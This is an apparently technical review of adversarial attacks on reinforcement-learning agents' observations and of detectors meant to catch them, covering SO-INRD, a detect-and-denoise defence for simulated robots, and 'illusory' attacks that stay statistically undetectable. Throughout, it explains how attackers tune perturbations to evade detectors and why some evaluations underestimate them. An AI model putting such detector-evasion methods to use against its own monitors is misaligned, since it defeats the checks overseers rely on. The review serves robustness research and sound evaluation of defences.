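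All six attacks were at least three years old when the paper appeared, and each perturbs every observation separately. The six do not include SA-RL or PA-AD, which are trained adversaries that plan over a whole episode. It is unknown whether their perturbations would raise 𝓛 as much. PA-AD, for example, pushes its perturbations to the edge of its budget instead of stopping at a local minimum.

### Two attacks designed to evade detection

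Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen first tried feature matching, the method that Tramèr and colleagues had used to defeat OAO on images. They used up to 1,000 PGD steps, with step sizes from 0.000001 to 0.01. OAO's detection rate fell to about 1% in all six games tested, so it flagged attacked observations about as often as clean ones. SO-INRD still detected between 86% and 99% of attacked observations.

Their other attack includes the detector's own statistic in the objective:

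$$\min_{s'}\; c\,J(s') + \|s'-s\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(s')$$

Here J is the Carlini-Wagner version of the cost, c is its weight, and λ sets how strongly the attack is optimized to avoid detection. Because 𝓛 depends on the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has no useful derivative, they used BPDA for that step. They tried values of λ from 0.001 to 10 and a range of learning rates and confidence settings, with up to 30,000 iterations. For FO-INRD, which uses random noise, they averaged the attacker's loss over 50 draws.

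The next table gives the detection rates for each game, again at a false positive rate of 1%. "C-W" is the Carlini-Wagner attack without any changes to evade detection, "FM" is feature matching, and "adaptive" is the Carlini-Wagner attack modified to evade the detector being tested.

| Game | SO-INRD, C-W | SO-INRD, FM | SO-INRD, adaptive | FO-INRD, C-W | FO-INRD, adaptive | OAO, C-W | OAO, FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
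| River Raid | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.863 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.902 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.955 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Pong | 0.850 | – | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 | 0.028 | – |
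| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.898 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Mean | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.629 | 0.549 | 0.326 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

Feature matching was a weak test of SO-INRD. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, the detector caught it more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack that did not account for the detector. Matching a clean observation's logits is enough to fool OAO, but feature matching is not designed to reproduce the cost function's curvature around a clean observation.

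Adding 𝓛 to the objective was far more damaging, raising the average share of attacks that SO-INRD missed from 14% to 37%. The share rose by less than six percentage points in Robotank, but from 5.5% to 55.5% in Alien. Still, none of the games had the near-total failure that feature matching caused in OAO.

### Does SO-INRD "remain effective"?

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen conclude that SO-INRD "remains effective" against attackers who know about it. It does perform better than chance, since even in Seaquest it flagged attacked observations 38 times as often as clean ones. The result is also stronger evidence than a test against attackers who don't know about the detector could provide. But its strength depends on how well they searched for attacks, and they limited the search in one important way.

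They found that harder-to-detect perturbations were less likely to change the agent's action, so they kept only settings that lost at most 10% of the attack's impact on the agent's performance. Some limit is reasonable, but 10% is strict. An attack that turns a 21–0 win in Pong into a 0–21 defeat shifts the result by 42 points, and the limit lets the attacker give up only about four of those points. An attacker who gave up half would still shift the result by 21 points. The adaptive results don't show how far detection would fall at that level of impact.

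The attack's objective also has a flaw. SO-INRD raises an alarm when 𝓛 is unusually high or unusually low, but the attack rewards ever lower values. It can therefore push 𝓛 through the normal range and out at the bottom. This objective isn't consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. A penalty that applies only outside the normal range would come closer:

$$\max\big(0,\; |\mathcal{L}(s') - \bar{\mathcal{L}}| - t\,\sigma\big)$$

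Searching over λ probably limited the damage, but a value that suits one observation may be too large for another.

The attack may also have used incomplete gradients. The gradient of 𝓛 includes second derivatives of J, which in a ReLU network leave out the corners between linear pieces, where the downward bends occur. An attacker could try computing gradients with a smooth approximation of the ReLU units.

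Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also cite their proposition as support for a basic trade-off between fooling the agent and keeping 𝓛 low. However, the proposition covers an attacker who minimises only J + D. If the objective also contains λ𝓛, the same proof gives

$$\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2 J) \ge -c - \lambda\,\lambda_{\max}(\nabla^2 \mathcal{L})$$

Nothing limits the last term, so J may bend downward at the attacker's solution as sharply as it does around a clean observation. The trade-off they found in their experiments may be real, but the proposition doesn't show it is unavoidable.

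The proposition also applies only to attackers who search near the true observation. Suppose an attacker instead replaces the current screens in Pong with genuine ones from ten seconds earlier. Their 𝓛 values come from clean play, like those the designers used to set the threshold, so SO-INRD should flag only about 1% of them. The attacker would need to replace the whole picture rather than change it faintly, but would not need to know anything about the detector. Visual foresight would be more likely to detect this attack, at least at the moment of the switch.

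### Several attacked steps in a row

An attacker often needs more than one wrong action, which gives the detector more than one chance. In Seaquest, SO-INRD missed 61.9% of adaptive attacks. If its misses on different steps were independent, the chance that it would miss all five steps of a short attack would be

$$(1-0.381)^5 = 0.619^5 \approx 0.09$$

The detector would raise at least one alarm within five steps, or a third of a second at the usual Atari speed, about 91% of the time. In RoadRunner, where the detection rate was 0.849, an attack would go undetected for five steps less than once in 10,000 attempts.

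More chances to catch an attack also mean more chances of a false alarm. Under the same assumption, the detector would raise at least one false alarm in about 5% of clean five-step stretches. If the operator waited for at least three alarms in five steps, false alarms would fall to about one stretch in 100,000. But the detector would then catch only 29% of five-step attacks in Seaquest, compared with 97% in RoadRunner.

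These figures are probably too favourable to the detector, because successive steps are unlikely to be independent. Neighbouring screens in a game look alike, so a perturbation that escapes detection on one will often escape on the next. If the miss rate averages 61.9% but varies from one situation in the game to another, the chance of missing all five steps is higher than 9%. It would be as high as 61.9% if the detector missed every step in some situations and none in others.

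Attackers can also deliberately link perturbations across steps. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, a network that reads sequences, to generate each perturbation using earlier observations and perturbations. They report that it lowered the victim's reward by about 3% more than earlier attacks based on future rewards. Linked perturbations make it harder to assume that the values of 𝓛 are independent across steps, though they may still be.

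An attacker with full access to SO-INRD could go further by computing 𝓛 for each altered observation before the agent sees it, and using only those that would not set off the alarm. At the published rates, this would leave about 62% of steps open to attack in Seaquest, 29% in Pong (about four decisions a second) and 15% in RoadRunner. The detector's true positive rate on the attacks carried out would be zero. The attacker would have to skip some important moments, and would need to compute each perturbation fast enough to keep up with the game.

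Dependence can also help the detector. After several wrong actions, the agent may reach situations that are rare in clean play, as agents did in Majadas and colleagues' experiments, and these situations may have unusual values of 𝓛 even without a perturbation.

Assuming that a detector and the network it protects succeed independently can also distort estimates of their combined performance. *A Few Large Shifts* made this assumption to estimate the combined accuracy of image classifiers and a detector, then measured that accuracy under an adaptive attack. The estimates were 3 and 6 percentage points too low for two classifiers and 5 points too high for a third. The equivalent test for SO-INRD would measure the agent's reward with the detector running.

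Independent tests could settle some of these questions, but none appears to have been published by October 2026, so the only detection rates available for SO-INRD seem to be those of its designers. Schott and colleagues list SO-INRD in their survey without testing it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it among earlier defences but uses three other detectors in its detection tests.

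## Detecting and repairing observations of simulated robots

SO-INRD detects suspect observations but doesn't replace them. A walking robot can't skip an observation, because it has to set the forces in its joints at every time step or fall over. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined a detector with a second network that estimates the true observation, much as visual foresight had done for Atari screens. It also tested the combination against an adaptive attack, and the robots' reward rose more often than it fell. A stronger attack should not raise the reward, so the defence may have done well only because the adaptive attack was weak.

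### How the defence works

The detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The network computes a range for each number in the code and draws a random value from that range. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries information from one step to the next, lets the network use earlier observations. Xiong and colleagues trained the detector only on clean sequences of observations, so it learned to rebuild a robot's ordinary motion and does worse on sequences that depart from that motion.

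The alarm sounds when the largest error in any single number exceeds a threshold C:

$$\|\mathrm{det}(o_t)-o_t\|_\infty > C$$

Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 numbers in its observation. If the detector rebuilds ten of them exactly and gets the last one wrong by 0.06, the error is 0.06. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the attacker's change, measured in the same norm. A detector that always rebuilt the true observation exactly would therefore catch every change larger than the threshold C and miss every smaller one.

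The second network, the denoiser, learns from pairs of attacked and true observations. To make the pairs, Xiong and colleagues took recordings of clean runs and computed a perturbation for each observation. Training brings the denoiser's output close to the true observation and also penalises it if the policy would act differently on the two. The robot never has to move under attack during training, which would be risky with a real machine. In use, the policy acts on the denoiser's output only after an alarm:

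$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(o_t) & \text{if } \|\mathrm{det}(o_t)-o_t\|_\infty \le C \\ \pi(\mathrm{den}(o_t)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Some later repair methods, such as the 2024 method DMBP that Sun and colleagues cite, use diffusion models for the same job.

### Four attacks on five robots

Xiong and colleagues used four attacks:

- The opposite attack moves the policy's action as far as possible from the one it would choose on the true observation.
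- The Q-function attack looks for the false observation ô that leads to the action with the lowest estimated future reward, which means minimising Q(o, π(ô)).
- The optimal attack is the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues (SA-RL).
- The enchanting attack uses a planner to work out a harmful sequence of actions, then perturbs the observation so that the policy picks the first of them. It plans again at every step.

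All four attacks are applied only when the agent's estimate of its future reward is low, for example when the robot is about to fall. The denoiser was trained only on pairs from the opposite and Q-function attacks, because the other two require running the robot under attack. None of the four attacks takes the defence into account.

The robots were five MuJoCo models, with observations of 11 to 376 numbers and budgets of 0.075 to 0.15. Each had one policy trained with PPO and one with TD3, whose policies always choose the same action for the same observation. The table gives the average reward under attack, first without the defence and then with it.

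| Robot | Policy | No attack, no defence | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | 3607 | 390 → 2219 | 960 → 3328 | 267 → 2814 | 1629 → 3287 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3206 | 271 → 2615 | 700 → 3569 | 247 → 3068 | 217 → 2751 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 4719 | 751 → 4005 | 478 → 4329 | 187 → 4772 | 762 → 4538 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4007 | 241 → 1785 | 3510 → 4737 | −38 → 1393 | 1582 → 1741 |
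| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9790 | 1770 → 8946 | 1603 → 8471 | 1017 → 8174 | 1802 → 8838 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 8069 | 1072 → 6115 | 1665 → 4218 | 833 → 3765 | 274 → 4477 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5805 | 603 → 3516 | −46 → 2137 | −893 → 2809 | 522 → 4729 |
| Ant | PPO | 5698 | −351 → 5404 | −157 → 1042 | 558 → 4574 | 196 → 5497 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 5531 | 431 → 4849 | 454 → 4042 | 585 → 5130 | 420 → 5125 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 4568 | 531 → 3161 | 406 → 3508 | 415 → 3630 | 396 → 1695 |

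The defence raised the reward in all 40 cases. Averaged over the ten policies, the defended robots earned 75% of their clean reward under the opposite attack, 76% under the Q-function attack, 74% under the optimal attack and 77% under the enchanting attack. The denoiser therefore did about as well on the two attacks it had not been trained on as on the two it had. Individual results varied much more, from 18% of the clean reward for Ant with PPO to 118% for Walker2d with PPO, both under the Q-function attack.

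The detector missed between 0% and 8% of attacked observations. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The lowest score was for Hopper with TD3 under the opposite attack. The detector missed almost no attacked observations in that test, so its recall was near 1. At that recall, precision is F1/(2 − F1), or about 0.69, which means roughly three in ten alarms were false. On clean runs, the same detector had a false positive rate of only about 1%. Both figures are possible if the attacker altered just 2 or 3% of observations. If the attacker altered more, the detector must have had a higher false positive rate during attacked runs, perhaps because a robot that has stumbled keeps moving oddly after the attack stops.

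False alarms do little harm here because the robot acts on the repaired observation and keeps going. The detectors wrongly flagged 1 to 5% of clean observations, and the defended robots lost at most 9% of their reward when not under attack.

### What the adaptive attack optimised

In the adaptive test, the attacker has access to the policy, the detector and the denoiser. For the opposite, Q-function and enchanting attacks, the attacker replaces π(ô) in the objective with π(den(ô)) and adds a term for the detector's error. For the optimal attack, the attacker trains a new adversary with the defence running. The next table shows how much the defended robot's reward changed from the unaware version of each attack to the adaptive version.

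| Robot | Policy | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% |
| Hopper | PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% |
| Walker2d | TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% |
| Walker2d | PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% |
| Ant | TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% |
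| Ant | PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% |
| Humanoid | TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% |
| Humanoid | PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% |

Adapting the attack lowered the reward in 16 cases, raised it in 23 and left it unchanged in one. The worst result for the defence was a 28% fall for Ant with TD3, from 3516 to about 2530. The largest rise, 63% for Hopper with TD3, brought the reward to about 3620, slightly above what the robot earned with no attack. The average change over all 40 cases was a rise of about 3%.

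Xiong and colleagues explain the rises by saying that the detector and denoiser are partly random, so the attacker can't predict their exact output, and that the attacker has to fool the policy and the detector at once. Both may well make the search for an attack harder. But an attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore it and use the unaware attack, so the best adaptive attack can't do less harm than the unaware one. Rises of a few per cent may be chance, since they are averages over a limited number of runs. A rise of 63% almost certainly means the search failed to find attacks that were available.

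Randomness is also a difficulty that attackers know how to reduce, by averaging gradients over many draws as they did against image-classifier detectors.

The attack optimises the action that the policy would take on the denoiser's output, den(ô), but when the detector stays silent, the policy receives the altered observation, ô, directly. An attacker who evades the detector may therefore have optimised the perturbation against a denoiser that never runs. A consistent attacker would either evade the detector and mislead π(ô), or let it raise an alarm and mislead π(den(ô)).

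The other problem is the direction of the detector term. The main text explains that the attack should lower the detector's error, but the formulas in the paper's Appendix B maximise an error, and they measure it from the clean observation o instead of the altered one ô. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\mathrm{det}(\hat o)-\hat o\|_\infty \;\ge\; \|\mathrm{det}(\hat o)-o\|_\infty - \epsilon$$

so once the maximised quantity passes C + ε, the alarm is certain to sound. If the experiments followed these formulas, the attacker was partly working to get caught. The mistake may be only in the write-up, and Zikang Xiong's public code repository for the defence is the place to check.

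The optimal attack avoids both problems if its adversary learns from the reward of the whole defended robot, but the reward still rose in five of its ten cases. Its training may not have found the best attack, either here or in the unaware tests. Without the defence, at least one other attack did more harm on five of the ten policies, which could not happen if the "optimal" attack were truly optimal at the same budget.

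### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A rising reward under a stronger attack is a known warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends checking that adaptive attacks outperform all others and that many-step attacks outperform single-step ones. Sabre, a defence for classifiers, failed the second check. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that Sabre's original evaluation found higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, and that correcting a single line of code was enough to break the defence.

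The easiest remedy for the robot tests is to run both versions of each attack and keep whichever does more harm. Doing this with the published figures turns the average gain of 3% into an average loss of about 6.5%. That loss is still modest, but an informed attacker could do at least this much harm, because the underlying searches are the same.

This correction also allows a fairer comparison with ATLA, Zhang and colleagues' method of training the agent and a learned adversary in turn. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes ATLA as able to produce policies that withstand strong attacks, after earlier robust methods had fallen short. Xiong and colleagues report that their defence earned a higher average reward than ATLA on six of ten policies and a higher worst-case reward on five. ATLA changes the policy, so any attack on the policy already takes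 that defence into account, but the attacks on the detector and denoiser did not. Using the lower of the defence's rewards under unaware and adaptive attacks does not change either count.

Further checks would examine the attack's search. The 2019 checklist suggests fixing a random defence to a single draw and attacking again. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason. If the search has finished, doubling the number of steps should make little difference. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) adds six measurements that can automatically detect when a gradient-based search has gone wrong.

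The most direct way to check whether an attack is strong enough is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They retrain only the network's last layer, so that it gives one answer near the clean image and another at chosen points on the edge of the perturbation budget. For defences with a detector, they choose edge points that the detector accepts. Every image is then guaranteed to have at least one adversarial example, and an attack that often fails to find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

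An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the test if the detector rarely raises an alarm, so Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted version, in which the attack must find a planted point that the detector flags. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed. One of these defences was a detector by Yang and colleagues, with a claimed accuracy of 99% under attack. The original attack had not targeted the detector, and a feature-matching attack that passed the test cut the accuracy to below 12%. Passing doesn't prove that an attack is strong, since two flawed evaluations also passed.

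A researcher could test the same adaptive attack on the robots by first retraining the policy's last layer so that some undetected observation within the budget makes the robot fall. If the attack misses that observation, the rises in reward are not evidence of robustness. If it reliably finds planted weaknesses but still can't harm the real defended robot, that is much stronger evidence that the defence works.

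### Why reward and detection rate can disagree

Xiong and colleagues report rewards but no detection rates for the adaptive attack. Their results don't show whether it evaded the detector, because the reward also depends on the quality of the repair and the harm done by any attack that gets through.

The detection rate and the robot's reward can change independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a robot earns a reward of 3,000 per run when it is not attacked. An attacker then alters 100 observations in each run. The detector catches 95 of them, the denoiser repairs those well, and the robot earns 2,900. One adaptive attacker makes the perturbations so faint that the detector catches only 40, but they are also too faint to change the robot's movements much, and it earns 2,850. Another doesn't try to avoid detection and looks for perturbations that the denoiser turns into the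 wrong observation. The detector still catches 95, but the robot acts on bad repairs and earns 900.

The published results include a case close to this last one, even without an adaptive attack. For Ant with PPO under the Q-function attack, the detector had an F1 score of 0.99 and a miss rate that rounds to zero, but the robot earned a reward of only 1042, compared with its usual 5698. The average repair error was 0.024, among the lowest in the study and far below the budget of 0.15. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, so the average could hide a large error in a few that matter for balance. For Humanoid with TD3 under the opposite attack, the detector missed 8% of attacked observations, the most in any test, but the robot still earned 88% of its clean reward.

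## Attacks constrained to look statistically normal

Each adaptive attack described so far targets one particular detector. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduces attacks against any detector that relies on the agent's observations and actions. These attacks limit how far the statistics of a whole run may depart from normal. If the limit is zero, no such detector can tell an attacked run from a clean one. On four simulated control tasks, a detector that flagged 76% to 100% of runs under older attacks flagged at most 4% under the new ones.

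### From the size of a change to its statistics

The agent can't measure how far a perturbation has moved an observation, because it never sees the true one. It can only check whether its observations follow from one another as they usually do. A small perturbation may therefore be easier to detect than a large one.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, had already made this argument about attacks that alter the agent's actions on their way to the environment. They measured detectability by the average amount of evidence an attack gives away at each step:

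$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

P is the usual distribution of the next state, P_φ is the distribution under attack, and I is in nats when the logarithm is natural. If an operator accepts one false alarm every T steps on average, even the best detector needs about ln(T)/I steps to detect the attack, and a CUSUM detector given both distributions comes close to this limit. For one false alarm an hour at Atari speed, T is 54,000, so an attack with I = 0.01 would take about 1,090 steps, or 73 seconds, to detect. In a simulated inventory problem, Russo and Proutiere's attack took roughly three times as long to detect as an attack with a conventional size limit, for a similar loss of reward.

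Illusory attacks apply the same idea to observations. The attacker looks for an alteration ν that solves

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big) \le \epsilon$$

R is the victim's total reward, ρ is the distribution of clean runs as the victim sees them, and ρ_ν is the corresponding distribution under attack. The bound ε limits the divergence, and B is the perturbation budget. A run here consists of observations and actions but not rewards, because Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim has no independent reward signal during deployment.

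### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the attack with a task that lasts a single step. The task starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses one of two actions. Its expected reward is 1 with no attack, 0 under an ordinary attack and 1/6 under an undetectable one. These figures fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and nothing for a wrong action:

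$$\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = 1$$

An ordinary attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, so the agent always chooses the wrong action. But the agent then sees state 1 in two runs out of three instead of one in three, so simply counting how often state 1 appears would reveal the attack.

The undetectable attacker always lies when the true state is 1, and lies half the time when it is 2. The agent then sees state 1 with probability

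$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$$

which is the normal rate, although two-thirds of its observations are false. It chooses correctly only when the true state is 2 and the attacker tells the truth, so its expected reward is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$$

Staying undetectable therefore costs this attacker a sixth of the damage.

An attacker who accepts a little risk of detection can regain some of the attack's effect. With a divergence limit of 0.01 nats, the attacker can lie about 60% of the time in state 2, which lowers the expected reward from 0.167 to 0.132. The ordinary attack has a divergence of ⅓ ln 2, or 0.23 nats. The paper gives about 0.11, perhaps because it uses a different logarithm base.

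### The limit on any detector

A detector reduces a whole run to a yes or a no. Processing data can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so the detector's answers can't differ more between clean and attacked runs than the runs themselves do. If α is the false positive rate and β is the share of attacked runs that the detector misses, then

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big)$$

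When the divergence is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the true positive rate, 1 − β, equals the false positive rate, α. A detector that flags 3% of clean runs then also flags 3% of attacked ones. The two error rates can be any pair that sums to 1, although Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both are 1/2. Watching more runs doesn't help, because their combined divergence is still zero.

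At ε = 0.01 nats, a detector with a 3% false positive rate can catch at most about 6% of attacks from a single run. It can do better by pooling evidence, since the divergences of independent runs add up. To miss only 10% of attacks at the same false positive rate, it needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.90}+0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.10}}{0.01}=\frac{2.10}{0.01}\approx 210 \text{ runs}$$

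Even the best detector may need more than this minimum. In the one-step task, a detector that watches a fixed number of runs can do no better than count how often state 1 appears. At 0.01 nats it would need about 490 runs, even if its designers knew the exact attack, and an attacker who wants a single crash would have succeeded long before then.

The limit applies only to detectors that use nothing beyond the agent's own observations and actions. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control or a trustworthy reward signal would provide evidence that the formula leaves out. This is why Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware and the wider system as well as building better detectors.

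### Two ways to build the attack

The first version, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call a perfect illusory attack, aims for zero divergence. It takes advantage of symmetry in the starting positions. If these are distributed evenly around a point c, the attacker replaces the true first state with its mirror image:

$$o_0 = 2c - s_0$$

From then on, the attacker computes each false observation from the previous one and the agent's last action, using the environment's own rules of motion. In effect, the agent controls a simulated robot while the real one receives the same commands.

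In CartPole, for example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Suppose the real pole starts out leaning slightly left, but the attack makes the agent see it leaning right. The agent pushes the cart right, which steadies the pole it sees and tips the real one further over. The agent keeps seeing a well-balanced pole until the real one falls. The run then ends while the pole still looks upright, which clearly shows that something is wrong, but the attack has already succeeded.

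The second version, the ε-illusory attack, learns its alterations by reinforcement learning. The attacker minimises the victim's reward plus a penalty for divergence, and adjusts the weight of the penalty, λ, as training proceeds:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \epsilon],\; 0\big)$$

Here η is a step size. The weight rises when the divergence is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the one-step task, where the divergence can be computed exactly, this method kept it close to the chosen limit.

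For the larger tasks, the divergence between whole runs is too hard to compute. Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced it with the average over the last 50 steps of

$$\big\|o_t - p(o_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big\|_2^2$$

where p is the next observation that the rules of motion predict from the previous false one. This is a distance and not a number of nats, so the calculation of 210 runs doesn't apply to these learned attacks. The motion in all four tasks is also deterministic apart from the starting position. A detector that knew the rules exactly could therefore notice even a small departure from them, whereas a perfect illusory attack makes no such departure.

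### The test against a dynamics model

The experiments used an anomaly detector from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023). The detector learns to predict each observation from the previous observation and action. Five neural networks each predict a range of possible next observations, and the detector draws 200 samples from each range. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual observation and a sample, averaged over the numbers in the observation. Haider and colleagues got the best results by using the smallest distance among the 1,000 samples, so an observation passes if even one sample is close to it.

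The detector was designed to pick up changes in a robot or its surroundings, such as heavier limbs or an outside force, and was not tested on attacks. For severe changes, its area under the ROC curve was between 0.85 and 0.96 on four tasks. For changes too small to affect the robot's reward, it was close to chance.

They also tested faulty sensors. In CartPole, the area under the curve was 1.00 for random noise but only 0.57 for a sensor that drifted slowly. Slow drift changes the reading little at each step, so one-step prediction errors stay small even when the reading ends up far from the truth. An illusory attack can exploit the same weakness. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) raises a separate objection, arguing that a method of this kind can't identify unfamiliar states as the source of a problem.

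Franzmeyer and colleagues fed the detector's scores into a CUSUM test and set its threshold so that it flagged about 3% of clean runs. They compared their attacks with SA-RL, the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the victim's average reward, with the share of runs flagged in brackets. SA-RL and the ε-illusory attack had a budget of B = 0.2 on observations scaled by their largest value, and the perfect illusory attack had a nominal budget of 1. Each figure comes from five random seeds, with 200 runs per seed.

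| Task | No attack | SA-RL | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3.1%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean runs, as the theory predicts. With a smaller budget of 0.05, it caught SA-RL in 76% of Pendulum runs, 81% of CartPole runs, 87% of Hopper runs and all HalfCheetah runs. It caught the ε-illusory attack in 1.5% of CartPole runs and in no runs on the other three tasks.

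More robust policies offered little protection at the larger budget. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to observations to make a policy less sensitive to small changes, improved performance under the older attacks by an average of 15%, and ATLA improved it by 8%. At the smaller budget, the gains were 61% and 10%.

### How much the attacker knew

The attacker had access to the rules of motion in every task, and the ε-illusory attack trained for four million steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the attack's limit on each task to the sensitivity of Haider and colleagues' detector. The attack keeps its one-step prediction error small, and the detector measures almost the same quantity. This makes the attack close to an adaptive one, although its objective does not include the detector's own score.

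The low detection rates for ε-illusory attacks are therefore evidence only about one detector and others like it. Some of the rates are too low for the attacks to be statistically invisible. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of about 1,000 attacked runs but 3.1% of clean ones. An attack with zero divergence would have set off about 31 alarms. Allowing for chance, the true rate for attacked runs could be as high as 0.3%, and even then the bound above gives a divergence of at least 0.045 nats per run. The false observations were probably closer to the detector's predictions than real ones are, so a detector that also flagged suspiciously low scores might have caught some of the attacks.

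Better detectors may already exist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that outperforms both earlier detectors of unfamiliar conditions and statistical tests for sudden changes. But no improvement in software can help detect a perfect illusory attack from the agent's observations and actions alone.

### What evasion cost the attacker

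Evading the detector reduced the attacks' damage but did not eliminate it. At the larger budget, the ε-illusory attack did 66% as much damage as SA-RL on Pendulum, 67% on HalfCheetah, 71% on Hopper and almost 100% on CartPole. It gave up about a third of the damage on most tasks and avoided nearly all alarms, whereas Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen let their adaptive attacks on SO-INRD give up only 10% of their impact.

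The perfect attack's results varied more. It did 96% as much damage as SA-RL on CartPole, 85% on Pendulum and 61% on HalfCheetah, but only 16% on Hopper. This version mirrors the starting position and relies on the real robot and the imaginary one drifting apart, without searching for harmful observations. Hopper starts from almost the same position every time, so its mirror image is nearly identical to the real start, and the two robots may stay close together for a while. A version that did search might do more damage and be just as hard to detect.

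Franzmeyer and colleagues also calculated a combined score that counts an attack as harmless whenever the detector flags the run. Under this rule, SA-RL's score falls close to zero, while the ε-illusory attack keeps most of its score. The rule favors the detector because it gives full credit for an alarm however late it comes. CartPole gives one point per step, so an average reward of 9.3 means that the pole fell after about nine steps, and an alarm in such a short run may come too late to act on. The published results give the share of runs flagged but not how long the alarm took.

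### Can people see the difference?

Ten graduate-level students who did not know the study's purpose watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. They first saw a normal run, then judged whether each of 42 further clips showed the same system. They called 34% of clean clips suspicious, compared with 32% of clips under ε-illusory attacks, 81% under SA-RL and 83% under an older gradient-based attack.

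The study found no significant difference between clean clips and illusory ones, but it was small. The percentages for each task are all multiples of 1/54, which would fit nine people judging six clips of each kind rather than ten. That makes about 108 judgements of each kind of clip across the two tasks, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long. People who watched a machine for hours might do better, but participants often suspected clean clips, which suggests that longer-term observers would raise many false alarms.

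### When the attacker has to learn the environment

A perfect illusory attack requires exact knowledge of how the environment works. A more realistic attacker would have to learn this by watching and get some of it wrong. Rani and Franceschetti's *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out when an agent can detect such an attacker. In their setting, the attacker first observes the system, then intercepts the connection, sends the agent invented states and steers the real system towards disaster.

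The simplest attack of this type replays recorded observations. An agent can catch it by adding a small secret signal to its actions and checking that the observations respond. This check wouldn't expose a perfect illusory attack, because the attacker computes the response to whatever action the agent took.

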